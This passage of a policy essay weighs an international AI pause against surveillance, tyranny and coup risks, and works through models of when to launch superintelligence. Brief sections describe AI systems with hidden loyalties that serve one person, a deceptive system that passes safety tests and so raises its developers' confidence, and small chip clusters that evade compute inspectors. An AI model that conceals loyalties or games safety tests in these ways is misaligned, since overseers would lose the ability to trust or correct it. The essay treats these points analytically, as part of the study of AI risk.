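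Bostrom's "easy nukes" are hypothetical nuclear weapons that could be made from common materials such as glass. Frontier AI is currently easier to police in one respect, because training it takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than glass. But it is harder to police in another, because many people profit from training AI models and much of that training would stay legal under most treaties. Bostrom wants preventive policing only for acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Enforcers of an AI treaty would have to decide which computations were forbidden, and they could abuse that discretion more easily than a rule against destroying cities.

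### Why a worldwide tyranny might last

The main source for the last step in the chain is *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, did not last longer. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan rejects the idea that these systems simply failed, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

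He thinks new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world, and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no better country to envy and no rival to fall behind, even if it stagnated.

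Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather risk death in a biological attack or let international inspectors search their freezers for anthrax when there was reason for suspicion. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", since the inspectors' employer might go on to search more than freezers. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He added that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could cause this one. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Ilya Somin guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far less than 50 per cent. He still considers the danger serious because the consequences would be so bad.

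Caplan's number covers every cause over a thousand years, and Somin's assumes a world government, so neither is an estimate of the risk from an AI treaty. Under a treaty on AI training, states would keep their own armies, laws and economies, and people could still compare countries and move between them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* describes the ability to move as an important protection that a world government would remove. To use another invented number, suppose a strict treaty had a 5 per cent chance of growing into a world government. Even if that government had a 50 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian, the treaty would add at most 2.5 percentage points to the risk of global totalitarianism.

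Caplan's argument also partly supports a ban. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the people who end them are secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that could detect disloyal thoughts or keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Advanced AI might help to invent both, so a regime that obeyed its own ban on AI would be giving up some of the tools it would most want. The danger is greater if the enforcers exempt themselves from the ban.

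### Why enforcement may have to reach further each year

A treaty that begins by inspecting a few large data centres may have to widen its inspections over time, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. If the computation required falls to a third of its previous level each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, after five years.

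Estimates of this rate vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from five months (a factor of 5.3 a year) to fourteen months (a factor of 1.8). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

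The next table shows what these rates would mean for inspectors if they continued for five years. The figures are based on a 100-day training run on chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 such chips today.

| Factor by which needs fall each year | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
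|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the interval) | 5 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 3 (close to the central estimate) | 4 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 1 × 10^23 | 28 |
| 5.3 (fast end of the interval) | 2 × 10^22 | 7 |

Inspectors can find 29,000 chips from their electricity use, but they could easily miss 120, which would fit in a small room. If the computing needed for the same work fell by a factor of 3 each year, after ten years a single chip could do it in about seven weeks, and AI would be much more like easy nukes. Better chips would make this happen sooner.

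The table probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress since 2012 came from changes that help large models more than small ones, so someone with 120 chips would gain less than a constant rate implies. A ban would also slow progress if researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs, though how much is unknown.

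Negotiators could try to slow it further by restricting research on algorithms. If that cut the factor from 3 to 1.5 a year, the run would still need about 3,800 chips after five years, and inspectors could keep focusing on data centres. But algorithms would be harder to control than chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies, because an algorithm can be an idea in someone's head or a page of code. To enforce limits on research, governments would have to watch scientists, censor publications and perhaps classify whole fields, much as in Bostrom's story about physics departments. Inspectors would have to monitor what people are working on from the first day, in order to avoid a search for small computers that may eventually be needed without research limits.

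A third possibility is to accept that the limit will weaken. Governments could treat the treaty as a way to gain five or ten years, and let it lapse when enforcement would require searching ordinary offices. This avoids the worst surveillance, but it helps only if people use the time well.

### Exemptions that leave the strongest systems in a few hands

An agreement could also concentrate power without any new surveillance. Most governments would want an exemption for national security, and many would rather license a few trusted developers than stop all of them. Either policy would leave the most capable systems with a few people. Bostrom and Ball both worry about this, as earlier sections described.

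*AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could enable a coup even in established democracies. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup with such AI.

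Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a coup. AI workers could be loyal only to the head of an institution, whereas human soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a system that appears to serve a whole government could obey one person. And a few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible. Davidson and colleagues argue that this can happen when one AI project is far ahead of the rest, or when only a few senior people within a project may use its best systems.

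A treaty with exemptions could make exclusive access more likely in two ways. If it shut ten laboratories and let a military one continue, no independent system could detect or resist misuse of the military one. Secrecy rules would also limit how many people inside the project knew what it could do. Such a treaty would make some of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend harder to apply. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is impossible if the treaty leaves only one. They also want developers to share frontier systems with several stakeholders, which a treaty designed to prevent proliferation would discourage.

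They also propose rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and closer oversight of frontier projects. These remedies fit well with a treaty, because inspectors who were already visiting the projects could check for all three. A halt without exemptions would do more, because nobody could use systems that surpass the best human experts for a coup if nobody could build them. The risk of a coup is therefore a strong argument against a ban with a military exemption, but an argument for a ban that covers everybody, provided that states obey it. Unfortunately, the most powerful states may refuse to sign without the exemption.

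Although wide access to AI capabilities makes it harder for one group to overpower everyone, it also makes it easier for many groups to cause a crisis that somebody can exploit. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The post argues that once comparable abilities spread to competitors and then to open models, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a politically useful moment.

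### Whether power would be safer without an agreement

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accepts that governments are dangerous but replies that anarchy is too. For AI, the alternative to an agreement may be a race. An inspectorate can stop people from training a model, but the winner of a race, if it had the only superintelligence, could also design weapons, run an economy and replace the soldiers and civil servants that every earlier ruler depended on. Wiener's rule therefore requires critics of an agreement to compare it with a race.

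The race might not have a single winner. Current leads are short, and if several companies and countries reached similar capabilities within months of each other, they could hold each other in check. A treaty that locked in a single licensed developer would then concentrate power more than having no treaty. Whether the race or the treaty is the greater concern therefore depends on how likely the race is to produce a decisive winner.

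Supporters of limits also reply that monitoring large data centres is very different from monitoring everyone. An inspector can check the power supply, count the chips and confirm that no large training run is in progress, without reading anyone's messages. Governments already inspect banks, aircraft and nuclear plants without putting the whole population under surveillance. This reply is strong as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, it becomes much weaker within about five years, so its strength depends on how long the treaty is meant to last.

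Governments can also divide control so that each party checks the others. In one version, which Bostrom calls "structured transparency", a monitoring system works only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official sees only the information needed for the task. An AI treaty might require American and Chinese inspectors to agree before anyone opened a company's records. Each side would have a strong reason to expose the other's abuses. But either side could also block a legitimate inspection, and the arrangement would do little for countries without a vote.

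Shared control is safest when the parties remain rivals in other respects. Caplan points out that a small number of totalitarian states could be almost as stable as one, as in George Orwell's *1984*, where three hostile empires keep each other in power. Two powers that jointly enforced an AI ban on everyone else and kept the best systems for themselves would check each other much less than might be expected of states that distrust each other. Giving smaller states a role in inspections and publishing the results would make such a bargain harder to hide.

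### Comparing a halt with the alternatives

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, compared four scenarios and rated the danger in each as low, medium or high. In MIRI's preferred scenario, states build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI, and eventually use it for a worldwide halt. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development everywhere. In a light-touch world, private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. In the sabotage scenario, states keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects.

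| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Although MIRI supports a halt, it does not rate its own proposal as low-risk for harmful lock-in, a category that includes a stable global dictatorship. It rates a halt no better on lock-in than light regulation or mutual sabotage, so the halt's advantage comes entirely from the other three risk categories. MIRI gives its worst lock-in rating to the national project, which would put the most capable AI under one government.

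If the ratings are right, a halt is at least as safe as every alternative in every column, and people would not need to agree on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. But the ratings are MIRI's own judgements, without probabilities, and "medium" could cover very different risks. A 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny under a halt and 1 per cent under light regulation might both count as medium. MIRI also lists the slower arrival of AI's benefits and the difficulty of implementing a halt as disadvantages, but neither has a column. A failed attempt at a halt could turn into one of the scenarios with a high risk of war.

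A government can also take the power to pause AI without nationalising the companies. Nationalisation would put frontier AI under the same leaders who command the army and the security services, which is close to the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most. With only a power to pause, officials could stop a training run but would have no AI system of their own to use against opponents. Several companies could keep competing between pauses, so the government could still buy from more than one.

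A power to pause could also be abused. A president could use it to threaten a company that criticised him, or to stop every developer except a friendly one. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring orders to apply equally to all developers above a published threshold, expire after a few months, and undergo court review. These conditions would also have to bind the government's own laboratories. Otherwise, a pause would give the government the exclusive access that leaving the companies in private hands was meant to prevent. A national power to pause would not restrain foreign developers, but states could use it to carry out an international agreement without creating a world police force.

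### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts to rate these dangers and many others. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and included researchers, policy advisers and engineers. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, except when they named their overall concerns. Eighty listed the centralisation of power as an area of expertise.

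For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The loss-of-control row uses the closest category in the study, AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals.

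| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Governance failure | Between 14% and 17% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts thus considered concentrated power about as likely to cause a catastrophe as loss of control. When all participants chose up to three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power, which ranked second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert called it perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. This supports the reply that power could become concentrated even without a treaty.

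The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of tyranny. Saeri and colleagues counted a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Their definition of centralised power includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert could therefore have been thinking of a monopoly that caused large financial losses, and another of a dictatorship. The average is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

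The ratings also do not measure the danger of governing AI too much. Saeri and colleagues define governance failure as regulation that is inadequate or cannot keep up with AI, so overly harsh regulation would not count. The list has no separate entry for abuse by regulators. An inspectorate that used AI to spy on dissidents might fall under surveillance or centralised power, but nobody asked the experts how likely a treaty was to produce such an inspectorate. The experts gave governments and regulators much of the responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks, which treats these bodies as part of the remedy. Saeri and colleagues say they did not examine the side effects of possible measures.

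The fall from 18 to 11 per cent is mild evidence that ordinary regulation reduces concentrated power on balance. It doesn't show that a worldwide halt would do the same, because the experts were imagining pragmatic, cheap measures, and each may have imagined different ones. To estimate the countervailing risk, researchers would have to describe a particular treaty, including its inspectors and exemptions, and ask the same experts how likely a lasting tyranny would be with and without it.

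## Models of what delay costs and what it saves

Even during a pause that nobody abuses, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Philosophers and economists have built models to compare those deaths with the lives a pause could save. Most of these models include background risk, which accumulates each year that advanced AI is not deployed, and transition risk, the one-off danger of catastrophe from deploying it. Waiting adds to background risk but gives researchers time to reduce transition risk.

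In his 2026 models, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might be born later, but he leaves that analysis for future work. He also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom puts the average living person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

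Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying has an average of 1/m years left, so never launching is worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

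x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life is equally good in both cases, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If it also doubled the quality of life, the limit would be about 67 per cent.

Bostrom has since told critics that the 97 per cent figure is only the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, on his assumptions, and not the level of risk that is acceptable. The figure depends heavily on two of those assumptions. One is that death is the worst that can happen. Some critics replied that a failed launch might leave people in permanent servitude or misery. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years of life are good, the figure would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

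The other assumption is that everybody gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain in years, so the average is a poor guide to whether they should agree.

### How long to wait

A government that can choose the launch date has a harder problem. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, all that matters is the chance of living to see a successful launch. The transition risk p starts at 50 per cent and falls continuously at a rate k of 20 per cent a year, so after t years it is 0.5 × e^(−0.2t). Meanwhile, people face a yearly background hazard of death, m.

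A short extra wait brings a gain of k × p, because the launch becomes safer. It also brings a loss of m × (1 − p), because some people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

p = m/(k + m).

For an individual with 40 years left, the annual hazard m is 2.5 per cent, and the best time for the transition is after about 7.5 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 11 per cent. For humanity as a whole, the relevant hazard is extinction from causes other than AI. If that is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time is after about 23 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 0.5 per cent.

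| Launch after | Chance that an average living person sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 years | 74% | 88% |
| 23 years | 56% | 97% |

Both columns make the same assumptions about AI. Someone who cares only about living people would accept a 9-percentage-point drop in humanity's chance of survival to raise the average person's chance by 18 points.

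The conflict is smaller if living people will make a modest sacrifice. One critic of Bostrom's paper modified his model so that people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the simplified model, a similar sacrifice lowers the individual's chance from 74 to 66 per cent and allows a wait of about 15.5 years. Humanity's chance of survival then rises to 96 per cent, almost as high as after a 23-year wait.

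The figure of 2.5 per cent also overstates deaths in the early years of a pause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Although the average person has about 40 years left, fewer than one person in forty dies each year because death rates rise steeply with age. If m is 0.8 per cent, the best wait in the simplified model is about 13 years instead of 7.5. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten the wait a little.

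### Who would accept more risk

Bostrom cites an earlier, minimal model by Damon Binder, published in 2021, that considers timing from humanity's point of view. It balances the same two risks and leads to the same rule. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, humanity should launch once the transition risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised that it could so easily be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

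He also pointed out that a government which cares mainly about its own survival would gamble sooner. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would launch once the transition risk fell to about 9 per cent, nine times humanity's limit. A safety improvement can therefore be dangerous. If researchers publish a technique that lowers the transition risk from 12 to 6 per cent, the government will launch at once, although humanity would have done better to wait. International limits could hold back governments whose own interests favour an earlier launch, a benefit that models with a single decision-maker leave out.

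Under the same rule, people of different ages would prefer different launch dates. In the simplified model, someone with 10 years left to live would wait about 2 years, while someone with 70 years left would wait about 10. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He rejects the opposing view that a life is "full" at about 70 and further years add little, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that old people now have little to look forward to mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

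### Bostrom's full timing formula

Bostrom adds up all the years people can expect to live, before and after the launch. If the starting risk is p0 and safety work reduces it by a fraction g each year, he sets r = −ln(1 − g) and finds the best waiting time:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table gives the waiting times from his formula.

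| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 5% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly. If safety hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and people die in the meantime. Long waits are best only if the starting risk is very high and progress on safety is slow but real. A supporter of a long pause who counts only people alive today therefore has to argue that both conditions hold.

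The result in the upper left of the table is hard to accept. The formula favours an immediate launch even though the starting risk is 50 per cent, when progress is 1 per cent a year. From humanity's point of view, with an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent, the simplified rule would delay that launch for about 170 years, until the risk had fallen to about 9 per cent.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

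Bostrom then adds three complications, which partly cancel out. In the case with a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 20 per cent a year, the wait was 7.3 years.

The first complication is that people may care less about the distant future. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the centuries of extra life are worth less, while the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. The best delay therefore rises to 7.8 years.

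Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the best wait falls to 5.6 years. Even if it were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 4.2 years, because the better that life is, the more a failed launch would lose. Advocates of speed therefore add little to their case by describing an ever better future.

Finally, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before, with the rate of decline taken from studies of health decisions. The wait then rises from 5.6 to about 6.5 years, and the risk at launch falls from 14 to about 12 per cent. This assumes only mild caution, and someone who cared much more about keeping the years they already expect would wait longer.

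### Why the best pause often comes late

The analysis so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom considers it more likely that progress would speed up once a superintelligence-capable system existed but was not yet widely deployed. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities in their work. He divides this period into a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and a long tail in which little improves.

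An invented example shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the transition risk is 20 per cent when the system first exists. It falls at a continuous rate of 150 per cent a year for six months, 50 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year after that. After 18 months it is 5.7 per cent. With individual mortality of 2.5 per cent, waiting is worthwhile until then under the simplified rule. Once the rate drops to 5 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 33 per cent, so the developer should launch.

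With an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent, humanity should wait about 21 years longer, until the risk is down to 2 per cent. If the later progress were only 1 per cent a year, humanity too should launch after 18 months. A short pause can therefore be best even when future generations are taken into account, if research soon stalls, although it would be hard to know that it had.

If the developer can also change how quickly it reaches this stage, Bostrom finds that in many cases it should hurry, to start the period of fast safety progress sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the developer being able to pause before launch. If a rival is close behind, or a government wants the system at once, the developer may lose the pause that was supposed to justify hurrying. An agreement made in advance could protect it. The burst of safety progress is also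 Bostrom's own assumption, which nobody can test before such a system exists.

Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model of safety tests, the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The best policy is to launch early after several passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. The expected delay is usually no more than a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

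These tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. They also rely on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones, so a deceptive system would make its developers more confident each time it passed.

The background death rate might also change during a pause. Near-superintelligent AI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, which would favour a short pause. When Bostrom doubles the death rate, the best pauses become only modestly shorter. A breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he says, a launch 50 years from now might make sense, because most people now alive could still expect to see it.

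Critics objected that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, since deaths during a pause are the main harm from delay in his models, and conventional medical advances might prevent some of them. He agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify later dates, but said progress has been slow so far.

### Häggström's objections

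In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's starting point rather than his arithmetic. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. Häggström finds it reckless of Bostrom to publish an analysis that leaves those people out and postpone the one that would include them. He fears that readers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can say they follow from only one perspective.

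Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of his paper. He said he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better view, and that philosophers often work out what a single position implies. He added that governments already act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future generations equally, since they spend much more on current needs than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave their debts to later generations.

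His reply about philosophical method is fair, but his reply about governments doesn't fully support his case. Someone can care much more about living people than about future ones and still refuse to risk there being no future people. In the earlier example, giving up a tenth of one's own prospects was enough to double the wait.

Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. People may want their children to inherit a world they recognise, or may not want to live for a thousand years. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, arguing that grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance younger people who want an earlier one for their parents' sake. His argument covers only people now alive, so it does not answer someone who cares about humanity's future.

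Häggström predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey. Bostrom infers what people care about from government spending, which is weak evidence about a choice that no government has put to its citizens. A useful survey would have to ask separately about the risk of extinction and the years of life gained, and make clear that refusing also has a downside. It would also need to ask whether respondents would impose their answer on others, since people may accept a gamble for themselves that they would not force on anyone else.

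Häggström's third objection is about consent. He thinks that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is reasonable. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The medical comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly lengthen the patient's life. But a pause also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who would have chosen the gamble. A majority vote would make either policy more legitimate without giving every individual a choice.

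Bostrom's formula also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certainty that a random tenth of humanity will die, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But the two differ morally, since in the second case 90 per cent of people would survive and humanity could recover. Anyone who thinks the death of everyone is more than ten times as bad as the death of a tenth should set a lower limit on acceptable risk than the one his models give.

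### What prosperity is worth

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first asks how much risk people should take for greater wealth, then adds longer lives as a separate benefit.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. If δ is 1 per cent, the risk from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should use it. If δ is 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

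How long people should keep using AI at an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. Economists describe this by a number, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. In the model, people should then use AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, extra money soon loses most of its value and life becomes more valuable, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent.

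In the second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The next table gives the highest extinction risk that Jones's planner would accept. In the two right-hand columns, AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
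|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, money can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because living longer is the same kind of benefit as not being killed by AI.

These results help to explain why Bostrom's limits are so high. If AI mainly makes people richer, a cautious planner should accept a risk of only a few per cent. If it doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to between a quarter and a third. Bostrom's 97 per cent requires people to live 35 times as long as they otherwise would. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far medicine could extend life, and a government that expects AI to speed up growth might still reasonably doubt that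 it will add centuries to people's lives.

Lowering the discount rate in Jones's model can reduce or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only infinite wealth, the acceptable risk for γ equal to 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. This is partly because Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Longtermists who would not gamble humanity's survival on a larger population have good reason to reject the 91 per cent figure.

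Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, although he says delay could be best for as long as the risk is falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's work to include a pause. The paper originally found no pause to be best because of a small programming error. According to a correction from August 2025, the code had stopped at local rather than global solutions, and new code finds pauses to be best for some settings.

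A newer model, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), includes a case in which the danger builds up gradually as AI makes the economy larger. It reaches a similar result about γ, which it calls θ. When θ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and more still if growth is faster. The agreement is useful because the two models were built independently, but both measure wellbeing in the same standard way, so they could share its mistakes.

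### Stagnation as a risk

In Jones's models, people who refuse AI are safe from extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead starts from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology stopped advancing while the extinction risk was 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of going extinct within a thousand years.

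In some models, civilisation moves through a series of technological stages, and the total risk depends on how dangerous each stage is and how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.4 per cent risk of catastrophe each year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 10 per cent. Faster progress therefore reduces the total risk, though it may look reckless to people at the time because danger rises sooner.

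Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why later stages should be safer by adding to their model a government that can give up some consumption to reduce danger. As people get richer, they have more to lose and miss the money less, so they spend more on safety. Danger can then rise and later fall, as pollution has done in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

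This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a pause. Ten years of stagnation at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds only about one percentage point of risk. A pause that lowered the transition risk of AI by more than that would be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner warned in an early draft that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but for that to happen, the background risk would have to be much higher or the pause would have to damage growth permanently.

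Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that their result applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. An AI treaty would delay one technology and let others continue. Delaying AI alone could lower total risk if AI is the main source of danger, but it could be worse than slowing everything if AI is the main source of protection, for example because it would design vaccines against engineered diseases.

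The other limit concerns transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed danger when people first try it, changing when it arrives does not change the total danger. Stopping development for good would avoid the danger from technologies not yet tried, but a pause helps only if people use the time to make the first trial safer, as Bostrom's timing models assume.

A comment in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* questions the rest of the argument, pointing out that stagnation might be better if danger is low now and the coming peak is very high. The benefit depends on how long stagnation lasts. If the peak carried a 30 per cent chance of extinction and the present danger were 0.1 per cent a year, standing still would be safer for about 360 years, during which humanity could look for a safer route. After that, the accumulated risk of standing still would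 exceed the risk of the peak.

The discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a different objection. States build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. In that case, wealth alone would not bring the safer stages the model depends on. The objection seems to apply to AI rivalry too, where the leading companies and countries are already rich. An agreement that reduced rivalry might do more for safety than either faster or slower growth.

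### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

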